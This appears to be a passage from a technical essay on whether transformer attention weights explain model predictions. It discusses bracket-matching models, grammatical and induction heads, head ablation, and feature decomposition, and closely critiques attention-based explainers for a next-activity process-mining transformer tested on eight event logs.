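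Wiegreffe and Pinter then consider a definition that only requires an explanation to be a plausible account of the decision, as when people rationalize what they have done. A second set of weights does not rule out such an explanation. Testing whether an explanation is plausible requires asking people, which neither they nor Jain and Wallace did.

Pruthi and colleagues asked three students to rate, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary network's attention maps scored 3.00. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored 1.00, since they mostly highlighted a single uninformative word. The maps that concealed the use of gender still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", and the students found them nearly as convincing as the ordinary ones, rating them 2.67.

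## Attention patterns in models whose task follows a known rule

Researchers can check whether a network has learned the right rule by using artificial tasks for which that rule is known. They can work out which attention pattern would follow the rule and look for that pattern in trained models. The experiments with replaced weights could not include this check, because nobody can write down the exact rule for judging a film review.

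### Matching brackets

A bracket language, or Dyck language, contains the strings whose brackets are matched by type and properly nested, such as `[()]` but not `([)]`. The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A language of limited depth has a fixed maximum for this number.

A model learns to predict the next bracket from the ones before it. Here is one prefix:

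| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `[` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Brackets 2 and 3 form a pair, and so do 5 and 6, while brackets 1 and 4 are still open. The next bracket may open a new pair, but if it closes one, it must be `)` to match bracket 4.

A textbook program solves this with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the last unmatched bracket is always on top. In a transformer that worked the same way, a head at position 6 would put all its weight on position 4. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, call this a stack-like pattern. Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported such patterns in trained models in 2020, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether they are typical.

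### Which patterns can solve the task

They first analysed a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. They proved that this model can predict optimally on strings of any length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer.

The proof uses the fact that a matched pair of brackets does not affect which bracket must close next. The same pair can therefore be inserted into a string thousands of times without changing the correct prediction. If the pair's two weighted value vectors did not cancel, the remainders would add up until they outweighed the contribution of the bracket that still needs closing, and the model would predict the wrong bracket.

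Let $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ be the first-layer vectors of a matching pair, and $e$ and $e'$ those of any two brackets that might act as the query. The condition on the attention scores is

$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^{T}\, W_K^{T} W_Q\, (e - e') = 0$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that produce keys and queries. The difference between the pair's two scores must therefore be the same for every query. Since the softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, an opening bracket that gets twice its partner's weight at one position must get twice its partner's weight at all of them. Its value vector then has to be half as long as its partner's and point the opposite way. With suitable vectors and a suitable feed-forward network, the condition is also sufficient.

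Even equal weights satisfy the condition, so the head doesn't have to single out the last unmatched bracket. In the next table, the three components of a value vector stand for `[` at depth 1, `(` at depth 2 and `[` at depth 3. The model also needs a start marker, so there are seven positions.

| Item | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1/7 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1: `[` | 1/7 | (1, 0, 0) |
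| 2: `(` | 1/7 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3: `)` | 1/7 | (0, −1, 0) |
| 4: `(` | 1/7 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 5: `[` | 1/7 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 6: `]` | 1/7 | (0, 0, −1) |

The output is (1/7, 1/7, 0). The deepest nonzero component belongs to `(` at depth 2, which is enough information for the feed-forward network to predict `)`. The attention map contains seven equal weights, which carry no information about the brackets. When Wen and colleagues trained models with the attention weights fixed at equal values, accuracy exceeded 99%.

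The theorem is narrower than this example may suggest. It assumes that the network normalizes the attention output before the skip connection adds the input. In the more usual order, balance is still necessary but no longer guarantees correct predictions at every length. The theorem's assumption about the first layer also forces the head to give equal weights to brackets 2 and 4, which have the same type and depth, so the head cannot produce the textbook pattern for this string. A less restricted first layer would only add solutions, as Wen and colleagues point out, but the theorem cannot be used to predict which solution training will find.

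### What training finds

Researchers trained ordinary two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models predicted the last closing bracket correctly in at least 97% of cases. Most of their attention patterns were not stack-like, and the patterns changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and even the random starting values.

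Wen and colleagues measured the variation by summing the squared differences between two models' attention maps. Across 40 random starts, the average for a 16-bracket string was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. They conclude that the heads tend to be very different. But random maps resemble one another because they spread their weight widely, so two maps can differ by much more than 2.85. Two heads that put all their weight on different positions in every row would differ by 2 per row, or about 30 in total for this string.

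Stronger evidence comes from their three-layer models, which they tested on strings of 19 brackets. The average variation was at most 0.23 in the first layer, where attention was close to uniform. It was 5.1 to 8.4 in the second layer and 23.6 to 25.7 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random maps. The models' last-layer maps therefore had very little in common, although every model was at least 97% accurate.

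The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and Wen and colleagues infer that training had not produced the correct parsing method in these models either, despite their high accuracy. Among models with the restricted first layer, those that departed further from balance tended to be less accurate on long strings. Training with a penalty for predictions that change when matched brackets are put in front of a string reduced the departures and improved the accuracy. When the researchers repeated the test with unfinished strings, the correlation disappeared, but the penalty still helped. Balance depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, so an analyst could not have determined it from an attention map.

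Wen and colleagues also found clear but misleading patterns. They trained a one-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying. The skip connection can carry each bracket straight to the output, so the model can copy without attention.

They claim only that readable patterns may be infrequent, not that such patterns never arise. Their main experiments used small models with one head per layer, and they acknowledge that larger models trained on ordinary language often have heads with readable patterns.

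### Heads that follow grammar

In ordinary language, grammar can serve as the known rule, because linguists can mark which word is the object of which verb. Eggen and colleagues summarize two studies from 2019 that compared attention with such relations. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that attended to a fixed neighbouring position or followed one grammatical relation, but no head covered several relations. Vig and Belinkov found that attention in another language model matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives examples from Clark and colleagues' work, including a head that links the verb "baked" to its object "cake" and another that links "her" to "lawyer".

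This evidence is observational. It establishes that some heads' weights follow grammatical relations, but not that any prediction depends on those weights.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) added a gate to each head in a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Each gate could shut off its head. They then continued training the model with a penalty on the number of open gates, so that it learned to use fewer heads. The specialized heads were the last to be shut off. Most of the remaining heads attended to neighbouring positions, followed grammatical relations or attended to rare words. According to Kadem and Zheng, removing 79% of the encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

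This is better evidence that translation relies on heads with grammatical patterns. But the remaining heads could adapt while the gates closed, so their final roles may differ from their roles in the original model. The experiment also removed whole heads, and a head may do more than follow the relation shown in its attention map.

### Heads that continue repeated sequences

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head attends from the second A to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. In a loan case with two document requests, such a head would attend from the second *Request documents* to the *Receive documents* that followed the first. It could do this in a model that had learned nothing about documents, because it relies only on earlier sequences repeating.

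Because the rule determines where the weight should fall, researchers can score every head by its average weight on the earlier B. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used this score to find induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The score measures only where a head attends, and it misses heads that match less literally, such as one in the middle layers that matched sounds. In a rhyming text, this head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which helped the model predict another line break.

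Interventions also provide good evidence. Kadem and Zheng report that Olsson and colleagues (2022) removed induction heads and found that models got worse at learning from examples in their prompts but kept other abilities. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made a more precise change. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", where the model normally predicts "Sally". At the first "Sally", they suppressed the part of the vector that marks the name of an aunt or uncle, but only where selected heads computed their keys. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead. This links the prediction to the reason the heads attend to "Sally", which removing an entire head cannot do.

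### Why removing a head often costs little

Researchers usually remove a head by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the head's average output over many texts. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that a large proportion of heads could be removed from trained models without much loss in performance, and that some layers could be reduced to a single head. The removed heads' attention weights summed to 1, as every head's do, so an attention map alone would not have shown that these heads were dispensable.

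Removing a head can change the prediction very little even if the head concentrates its weight on one or two items. The head may attend to an item with a very short value vector, as many BERT heads do with separators, or another head may pass on the same information. Suppose two heads both pass on information about the credit check. Removing either one lowers the probability of *Make offer* from 0.80 to 0.78, but removing both lowers it to 0.40. Testing one head at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant, a problem that Kadem and Zheng discuss. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) describes such redundant paths in GPT-2.

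Removing a head can also change how other heads behave. Kadem and Zheng mention "backup heads" that become active only after a removal. Kamath and colleagues suspected something similar in the Aunt Sally experiment, where they had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get an effect. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. A small loss after a removal therefore shows that the model can do without the head, but the intact model may still have been using it.

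It is less clear whether heads with readable patterns are more important than others. Kadem and Zheng write that Voita and colleagues' position-following heads had high weights but were among the least important. This is hard to reconcile with Voita and colleagues' own summary, in which the most important and confident heads had consistent and often interpretable roles. Also in 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's heads and found that the most important one in a layer usually had no readable pattern. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tests define importance differently. Kovaleva and colleagues left the other heads unchanged, whereas Voita and colleagues let them adapt.

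A large loss is also ambiguous. The model may fail because setting a head's output to zero gives later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. Using the head's average output instead reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### Why a head attends where it does

An attention map displays the weight on an item without the reason for it. Recent work looks for the reason in the dot product of query and key. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few "features". Each feature is a direction that they label by looking at the texts in which it is active. If the vector at the attending position contains features $f$ with strengths $a_f$, and the vector at the other position contains features $g$ with strengths $b_g$, the score before the softmax is

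$$s = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; f^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

so each pair of features contributes a separate amount to the score.

In the first loan example, *Check credit* had a scaled score of 2.5 and a weight of 0.60. If 0.6 of this score came from a key feature for credit checks and 1.9 from a key feature for the second position in a case, the head would be attending mostly to whatever comes second. If clerks later ran the check fourth, most of the weight would move away from it. A model with the two amounts reversed could produce the same attention map, but most of the weight would then stay on the check when it moved to fourth.

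Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, in one example asking it whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group when it doesn't. An attention map that averages over heads could therefore look similar for a yellow banana and a red one, although the model answers "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. When Kamath and colleagues kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

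The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The attention heads seemed to check directly whether "banana" and the colour in the question fit. The same heads also distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one. Without the decomposition, someone who saw a high attention weight on "banana" could easily have misjudged the model's method.

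In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) decompose attention differently, by looking for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match, such as a set for a category of meaning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) explains a single attention link similarly to Kamath and colleagues, using an example where the model must turn "large" into its opposite.

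Luger and colleagues found several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention maps are easy to misread. One head attended within years, within long words that the model had split into pieces, and between line breaks, three behaviours with no obvious connection. To test another head, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, the opposite of what a reader would expect.

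In a text about Zambia, the same head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when it was attending from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". This is an example of the mixing that happens in later layers, and the label "a" on the attention map does not show it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The experiment changed the text and measured the effect on the weight, not on the model's prediction, so it helps to explain why the head attended to "a" but does not establish that the prediction depended on it.

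These methods explain an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those positions matter. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that determine the score may not be the ones that affect the output. Kamath and colleagues address this by also calculating how much of the link between two features passes through each head. But they studied only a few prompts, and in some of them the error terms hid part of the computation.

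### When a pattern counts as evidence

A high weight on *Check credit* in one application is weak evidence that the model has learned the bank's rule that an offer requires an earlier credit check. The evidence would be stronger if a head attended to the check wherever it occurred and the analyst had specified this pattern before looking at the maps. But the copying model shows that even a regular pattern may be irrelevant to the output. The analyst therefore also has to show that intervening on the head, or on the features that draw its attention, lowers the probability of *Make offer* in the cases where the rule implies it should fall. Even then, the dependency may hold only for the kinds of case in the log, so the model also needs testing on process behaviour that was not in its training data.

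The lack of an expected attention pattern is usually weak evidence that a model has not learned a dependency. The bracket models with equal attention weights lacked the expected pattern but solved the task, because information from every bracket still reached the output.

A weight close to zero can be more informative if the information has no other route to the prediction. In a one-layer transformer that predicts only from the last position, an earlier event can affect the prediction only through the last row of each head's map. If all the heads give *Check credit* almost no weight there, and its value vector is not unusually long, the prediction hardly depends on that event. If this happens in many cases where the credit check should decide between an offer and a rejection, it is good evidence that the model has not learned the rule. The argument does not work for models that average over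 all positions or have several layers, because information can reach the prediction by other routes.

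## A next-activity transformer tested on eight event logs

This argument from near-zero weights does not work for the process transformer that Käppel and colleagues examined, because its prediction draws on every position in the prefix. They asked whether its attention weights can explain its predictions and show how well it has learned the order of steps in a process. They had noticed that the developers of an earlier process predictor, a recurrent network with attention, cited Serrano and Smith's warning about attention but ran none of Serrano and Smith's tests. Käppel and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, concluded that the weights can be trusted, and then built two methods that turn them into a graph of the process.

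### The model and the logs

The design comes from *ProcessTransformer* (Bukhsh, Saeed and Dijkman, 2021). The program pads each prefix with zeros to a fixed length, and an embedding layer turns each activity name into 36 numbers. A single attention block with four heads moves information between positions, while skip connections carry each position's own vector past the heads. Global max pooling then keeps the largest value of each component across all positions. If the vectors at three positions are (3, −1), (1, 2) and (0, 1), the pooled vector is (3, 2), and the third position has no effect on it. The output layer turns the pooled vector into a probability for every activity.

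The attention map is harder to interpret with max pooling than with mean pooling. Averaging an event's column no longer gives that event's share of the pooled output, because each component of that output can come from a different position, and so from a different row of the map.

If the software divides the 36 numbers equally among the four heads, a head's weights are unique only for prefixes of up to 10 events. If each head instead has value vectors of 36 components, the limit is 37 events.

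Käppel and colleagues trained this model on eight logs:

| Event log | Cases | Activities | Average events per case | Longest case | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC12 | 13,087 | 24 | 20.0 | 175 | 4,366 |
| BPIC12_O | 5,015 | 7 | 6.2 | 30 | 168 |
| BPIC12_W | 9,658 | 7 | 17.6 | 156 | 2,643 |
| BPIC12_WC | 9,658 | 6 | 7.5 | 74 | 2,263 |
| BPIC13_CP | 1,487 | 4 | 4.5 | 35 | 183 |
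| BPIC13-I | 7,554 | 4 | 8.7 | 123 | 1,511 |
| Helpdesk | 4,580 | 14 | 4.7 | 15 | 226 |
| Sepsis | 1,050 | 16 | 14.5 | 185 | 846 |

Four of the eight logs record the same loan process. BPIC12_O contains only the BPIC12 events whose names begin with "O_", BPIC12_W contains those that begin with "W_", and BPIC12_WC contains only the completed events from BPIC12_W. Agreement among these four logs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among logs of four separate processes.

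For each log, Käppel and colleagues trained a model on a random 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The F1 score, weighted by how often each activity occurs, averaged 0.74 across the logs and ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. They argue that much higher scores are out of reach because the model receives only activity names. These names often do not determine what happens next, so the model predicts whatever happened most often.

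### Freezing the attention parameters

Wiegreffe and Pinter had given every word an equal weight to test whether a network needs attention. Käppel and colleagues adapted this test to processes in Experiment 1. They trained an ordinary model and an otherwise identical one whose attention parameters were frozen "to uniform weights" during training. They repeated the training five times with different random starting values. After running every test prefix through both models, they averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the models' attention weights and the total variation distance (TVD) between their predictions.

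A high JSD with a low TVD would count against attention, because very different weights would have led to almost the same predictions. The researchers reported good results for BPIC12_W, Helpdesk and Sepsis. On BPIC12 the weights differed more, but the predictions also changed, with a TVD clearly above zero. The researchers concluded that the attention weights of these models can be trusted.

However, the parameters they list include the query, key and value matrices and the output matrix $W^O$. As described, the frozen model differs from the ordinary one in more than its attention weights. Suppose "uniform" means that every entry of a matrix is 1, and the embeddings of *Check credit* and *Receive documents* are (2, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying an embedding by such a value matrix adds up its components, so both events get the value vector (1, 1). Other positions then receive the same vector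 from either event, and no choice of attention weights would make the two distinguishable.

Training can still adjust the embeddings until their sums differ. But each event can pass on only one number, repeated in every component and the same in all four heads, while an ordinary head passes on several independent numbers. If the frozen model makes different predictions, the information lost in the value vectors could be the entire reason.

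Filling the query and key matrices with ones would not make the attention weights equal, because the scores would still depend on the sums of the embeddings. Perhaps Käppel and colleagues set the weights themselves to equal values, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. Even so, freezing the value and output matrices as well would change two things at once. A cleaner control would hold only the query matrix at zero. Every score would then be zero, so the softmax would produce equal weights, and the value and output matrices could still be trained.

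The experiment also measures whether predictions differ, not whether they get worse. Two models trained separately will disagree somewhat anyway, especially where activity names don't determine the next step. The plot of the results shows some of this variation by including ordinary models with other starting values, but the text does not report how much further the frozen models were from the baseline. It also omits their F1 scores, which Wiegreffe and Pinter used to decide whether a task needs attention. A frozen model with a TVD of 0.2 might predict the next activity just as well as the ordinary one.

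Short cases also make this test easier to pass. If a head puts all its weight on one event, the JSD between its weights and equal weights is 0 for a prefix with one event, 0.22 for two events, 0.38 for four and 0.59 for twenty. Helpdesk cases average fewer than five events. If the frozen models had equal attention weights, the Helpdesk models could hardly have reached a JSD high enough to count against them. Length cannot explain all the results, though, since BPIC12_W and Sepsis have long cases and also did well.

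### Masking an event in two ways

In Experiment 2, Käppel and colleagues masked one event at a time and made two new predictions for each masked event. For one, they replaced the event in the prefix with a padding symbol. For the other, they left the prefix intact but set the event's row and column to zero in every head's attention matrix. They then calculated the TVD between the two predictions.

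The two kinds of masking close different routes:

| Route | Event masked in the prefix | Event masked in the attention matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Other positions receive the event's value vector | Closed | Closed, because the column is zero |
| The event's own position receives value vectors from other positions | Open, with padding as the query | Closed, because the row is zero |
| The event's embedding reaches the pooling step through the skip connections | Closed | Open |
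| The event's score lowers the weights of other events | Closed, but the padding symbol may have a score of its own | Open, because the other weights keep their values |

On nearly all logs, the TVD was mostly close to zero, with small deviations on Helpdesk. Käppel and colleagues inferred that changing the attention matrix affects the output in about the same way as changing the input, and that particular weights can therefore serve as an explanation.

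This inference is too strong, because the test compares the two masked predictions only with each other. In the next example, the model can predict either *Make offer* or *Reject*, and gives *Make offer* a probability of 0.80 before any masking. The second column shows the average weight each event receives.

| Masked event | Attention weight | *Make offer*, masked in the prefix | *Make offer*, masked in the attention matrices | TVD between the two |
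|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check credit | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Receive documents | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Review file | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The two maskings give almost the same result for every event. But masking *Check credit*, the event with the largest weight, hardly changes the original prediction, while masking *Review file*, the one with the smallest, lowers the probability by about 0.5. So a model could pass this test even if its weights ranked the events in the reverse order of their effect on the prediction.

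The two versions can also agree simply because the masked event doesn't matter. If the last event is enough to predict the next one, masking any earlier event leaves the prediction unchanged in both versions, and the TVD is zero. Most of these comparisons come from long cases, because a case of $n$ events has $n-1$ prefixes, and masking every event in each of them takes $n(n-1)/2$ steps. That is 190 steps for a BPIC12 case of average length and 15,225 for the longest.

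Comparisons are informative when both maskings change the prediction by a similar amount. Masking an event in the attention matrices leaves the skip connection open, so similar changes suggest that the model uses the event mainly through its attention heads. They would not show that an event with a weight of 0.60 has more influence than one with a weight of 0.15. Testing that requires comparing the weights with the change from the original prediction.

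Both kinds of masking also give the model values it did not encounter in training. One puts padding between events, although padding normally fills the unused end of the input. The other sets a column of attention weights to zero, so the remaining weights in each row add up to less than 1, which never happens when the weights come straight from a softmax.

### The Backward Explainer

Käppel and colleagues accepted the weights as reliable and then used them to draw graphs of what the model had learned. In the simpler of their two methods, the Backward Explainer, an arrow from one activity to another means the first was relevant to predicting the second.

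Suppose a prefix contains *Check credit*, *Receive documents* and *Review file*, and the model has two heads, as in the paper's illustration of the method. Each cell below lists the weights for the three events in that order.

| Attending event | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check credit | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Receive documents | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Review file | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |

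The method adds up each event's column over all $h$ heads:

$$S_j = \sum_{n}\sum_{i=1}^{h} M^{i}_{nj}$$

where $M^i_{nj}$ is the weight that event $n$ gives event $j$ in head $i$. The totals are 1.0 for *Check credit*, 3.0 for *Receive documents* and 2.0 for *Review file*. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Change the prefix at random many times. Keep the versions whose predicted distribution stays close to the original one, as measured by the cosine distance between the two.
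2. Calculate the column sums for each version and add them up by activity.
3. Scale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. With only the unchanged prefix, dividing by the largest total gives 0.33, 1.00 and 0.67.
4. Keep the activities above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps *Receive documents* and *Review file*.
5. Keep the next activities whose predicted probability is above another threshold. If the model predicts *Make offer* at 0.80, *Reject* at 0.15 and *Call customer* at 0.05, a threshold of 0.10 keeps *Make offer* and *Reject*.
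6. Draw an arrow from each activity kept in step 4 to each one kept in step 5, which makes four arrows here.
7. Add the arrows to a graph for the whole log and remove shortcuts.

Step 7 removes an arrow from activity $u$ to activity $v$ if the graph also links $u$ to the last activity of the prefix and that activity to $v$. An earlier prefix ending with *Receive documents* has probably already produced an arrow from *Receive documents* to *Review file*. If so, the method deletes the arrow from *Receive documents* to *Make offer*, because the graph already has a path through *Review file*.

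Käppel and colleagues intended step 7 to remove links between activities that do not directly follow each other. But a rule that an offer requires an earlier credit check links two such activities, so step 7 could delete the arrow even if the model had learned the rule and its weights reflected it. The pruning also makes the graph look more like an ordinary process map, whatever the model has learned.

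Summing attention weights by activity favours activities that repeat. In a prefix of five events in which *Call customer* occurs twice and three other activities occur once each, equal attention weights would give *Call customer* twice the total of any other activity. With a threshold of 0.6, it would be the only activity classed as relevant.

Step 1 adds some information that doesn't come from attention. When a random change removes an event that the prediction depends on, the prediction changes and the method discards that version. The versions it keeps therefore still contain the influential events but sometimes lack irrelevant ones. If *Review file* appears in all ten remaining versions and *Check credit* in only five, *Review file* will have about twice the total even if every attention weight is equal.

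### The Attention Exploration Explainer

Once the Backward Explainer has drawn an arrow, only the pruning step can remove it, even if many later prefixes provide evidence against it. The Attention Exploration Explainer instead collects scores from all prefixes before it draws any arrows, and negative scores count as evidence against an arrow.

It finds the relevant activities as before. For every subset of their positions, it then makes one version of the prefix with those positions masked and another with all the other positions masked. The number of predictions grows quickly with the number of relevant positions, since ten positions already have 1,024 subsets.

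Each masked version then adds to the scores. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of a likely next activity before and after masking, and let $\psi$ and $\psi'$ be an activity's scaled attention totals before and after masking. A masked activity scores $p\,\psi$ if the probability changed and $-p\,\psi$ if it stayed about the same. An unmasked activity scores $|\psi-\psi'|\cdot|p-p'|$ if the probability changed and $p\,\psi'$ if it stayed about the same.

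Suppose the method masks *Receive documents* in the loan prefix. Its total before masking was 1.00. The totals of the visible events rise from 0.33 to 0.40 for *Check credit* and from 0.67 to 1.00 for *Review file*. The scores for *Make offer*, which had a probability of 0.80, are then:

| Activity | If the probability falls to 0.50 | If it stays at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Check credit (visible) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
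| Receive documents (masked) | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Review file (visible) | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The score for *Receive documents* would also be 0.80 if the probability had fallen to zero. Masking an activity therefore determines only whether its score is positive or negative, while attention determines the score's size relative to those of other activities. This discards information, because the size of the fall in probability would measure influence more directly.

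The method sums the scores over all prefixes, separately for the two kinds of masking. It then scales each predicted activity's scores to add up to 1 and draws an arrow wherever a score exceeds a threshold for either kind of masking. This scaling could reverse the signs of the scores when negative scores outweigh positive ones. For example, scores of 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2 add up to −0.2, and dividing by that total turns them into −0.5, 2.5 and −1.0. The activity with the strongest evidence against it would then get the arrow. The description of the method does not show how the program avoids this.

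### Results on five metrics

To evaluate the graphs, Käppel and colleagues turned them into rules. Each activity gets one rule that lists its direct successors, such as "after *Review file*: *Make offer* or *Reject*". A rule has a single activity on its left side, so it cannot express that an offer requires both a credit check and the documents. The table gives the averages over the logs:

| Metric | What it measures | Backward Explainer | Attention Exploration Explainer |
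|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correlation, from −1 to 1, between an activity's importance for the model and for the explainer when it is masked | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | F1 score of the rules as predictions of the model's output | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Continuity | How similar explanations are for slightly different prefixes, from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Contrastivity | How different explanations are for dissimilar prefixes, from 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
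| Compactness | Average number of successors in a rule | 1.23 | 2.44 |

Correctness is the best evidence that these explanations are useful, because it compares them with the effects of an intervention. On individual logs, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 for the Backward Explainer and from 0.48 to 0.73 for the Attention Exploration Explainer. Käppel and colleagues take these values as a clear sign that high attention weights are associated with the activities that decide a prediction.

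But the metric tests the whole explainer, and attention is only one part of it. Both methods draw arrows to the activities that the model predicts as likely. If masking *Review file* changes the model's prediction from *Make offer* to *Reject*, the explanation can change just because the arrows now point to *Reject*. A method that linked the last event to the predicted activity without using attention would also respond to this change. The Attention Exploration Explainer also masks events itself, so for this method the metric partly compares one masking test with another.

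Käppel and colleagues describe the two methods as nearly identical in correctness and report an average difference of −0.01. The average is −0.01 only if the Backward Explainer's missing value for BPIC13-I counts as zero. On the seven logs with values for both methods, the Attention Exploration Explainer scores about 0.09 lower on average. Käppel and colleagues say it is less correct on some logs because it finds more links, some of which are wrong. They expect this to cause the most trouble in a process like Sepsis, where almost every case follows its own sequence, and in Helpdesk, where the process changed over time.

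Completeness varied much more. On BPIC12, the log with the most activities, it was 0.06 for the Backward Explainer and 0.07 for the Attention Exploration Explainer. Käppel and colleagues found that the arrows were often correct but many were missing. If precision were perfect, an F1 score of 0.07 would mean a recall of about 4%, so the rules captured very little of what the model predicted on this log.

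The Attention Exploration Explainer's higher average completeness comes mostly from the two BPIC13 logs, where it scored 0.79 and 0.77. Those logs have only four activities, and each of its rules there lists about two of them as successors. Without those logs, the averages are 0.16 for the Backward Explainer and 0.21 for the Attention Exploration Explainer.

Käppel and colleagues treat compactness as secondary because a short explanation is of little use if it is wrong. They report an average of 0.19 successors per rule for the Backward Explainer on the two BPIC13 logs, which would mean that most activities have no arrow. The same value and standard deviation appear under continuity for BPIC13-I, so at least one of these entries may be a copying error.

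### Explanations that hardly change

High continuity means that a small change in the prefix hardly changes the explanation. Käppel and colleagues take it as a sign that the methods are robust, but continuity should be read together with contrastivity, because an explainer that returned the same graph for every prefix would have perfect continuity and zero contrastivity. The Attention Exploration Explainer has a continuity of 0.93 and a contrastivity of 0.12, so it comes close to giving the same explanation for every prefix.

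Käppel and colleagues attribute the low contrastivity to the model. They argue that because it receives only activity names, it learns only the most frequent paths and makes a "standard" prediction even when the prefix is strongly altered. The explanations then stay the same because the predictions do not change. BPIC12 is a partial exception, with a contrastivity of 0.45 for the Backward Explainer and 0.26 for the Attention Exploration Explainer.

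This reading is plausible, but the metric alone is not enough to confirm it. The explanations would also stay the same if the thresholds, the pruning or the merging of many prefixes hid a change in the predictions. Reporting the TVD between the predictions for dissimilar prefixes alongside the contrastivity of their explanations would distinguish the two possibilities.

If Käppel and colleagues are right about the model, their result weakens the evidence from Experiment 2. If a model gives its standard prediction even after strong changes to a prefix, masking a single event in the prefix or in the attention matrices will rarely change that prediction. The TVD between the two masked versions will then be near zero whatever the attention weights are. The same property would also limit what the model can have learned. In the loan example, it might predict *Make offer* after *Review file* because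 most cases went that way, even for an application without a credit check.

### Is attention a reliable basis for explanation here?

Earlier researchers had hypothesized that networks trained to predict the next activity also learn the structure of the process. This was still an open question, and Käppel and colleagues used the graphs to examine it for transformers. They conclude that attention weights are effective for checking and visualizing how well the transformer has learned a process. They add that a model trained only on activity names cannot learn the process fully.

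The evidence for the conclusion lacks a control. The simplest would be to rerun both methods on the same models after replacing the attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. If correctness stayed at 0.60 to 0.70, the masking, the random changes to the prefixes and the predicted activities would account for the result without attention. If it fell sharply, that would be good evidence that the weights identify influential activities. Käppel and colleagues write that they could not make a fair comparison because no other global explainer existed for transformers, but this control doesn't need one. Their code is public, so other researchers could run the control.

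Some of the limitations they list concern the attention weights. They added up the weights of all four heads and left open what each head learns. If one head gives *Check credit* a weight of 1 and the other three ignore it, the sum is 1, the same as if each head gave it 0.25. They also used fixed thresholds to decide which arrows appear, and they suggest adapting the thresholds to each prefix. They would also like to replace their masking and random changes with more careful operations, such as those of LORELEY, an explainer that avoids creating prefixes the process would not allow.

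Missing arrows are the main difficulty in checking a model with such a graph. If the graph has no arrow from *Check credit* to *Make offer*, the model may not have learned the rule, or the method may have removed the arrow by pruning or thresholding. When completeness is as low as on BPIC12, a missing arrow is very weak evidence about the model. An arrow that does appear is more informative, but confirming it still requires an intervention.

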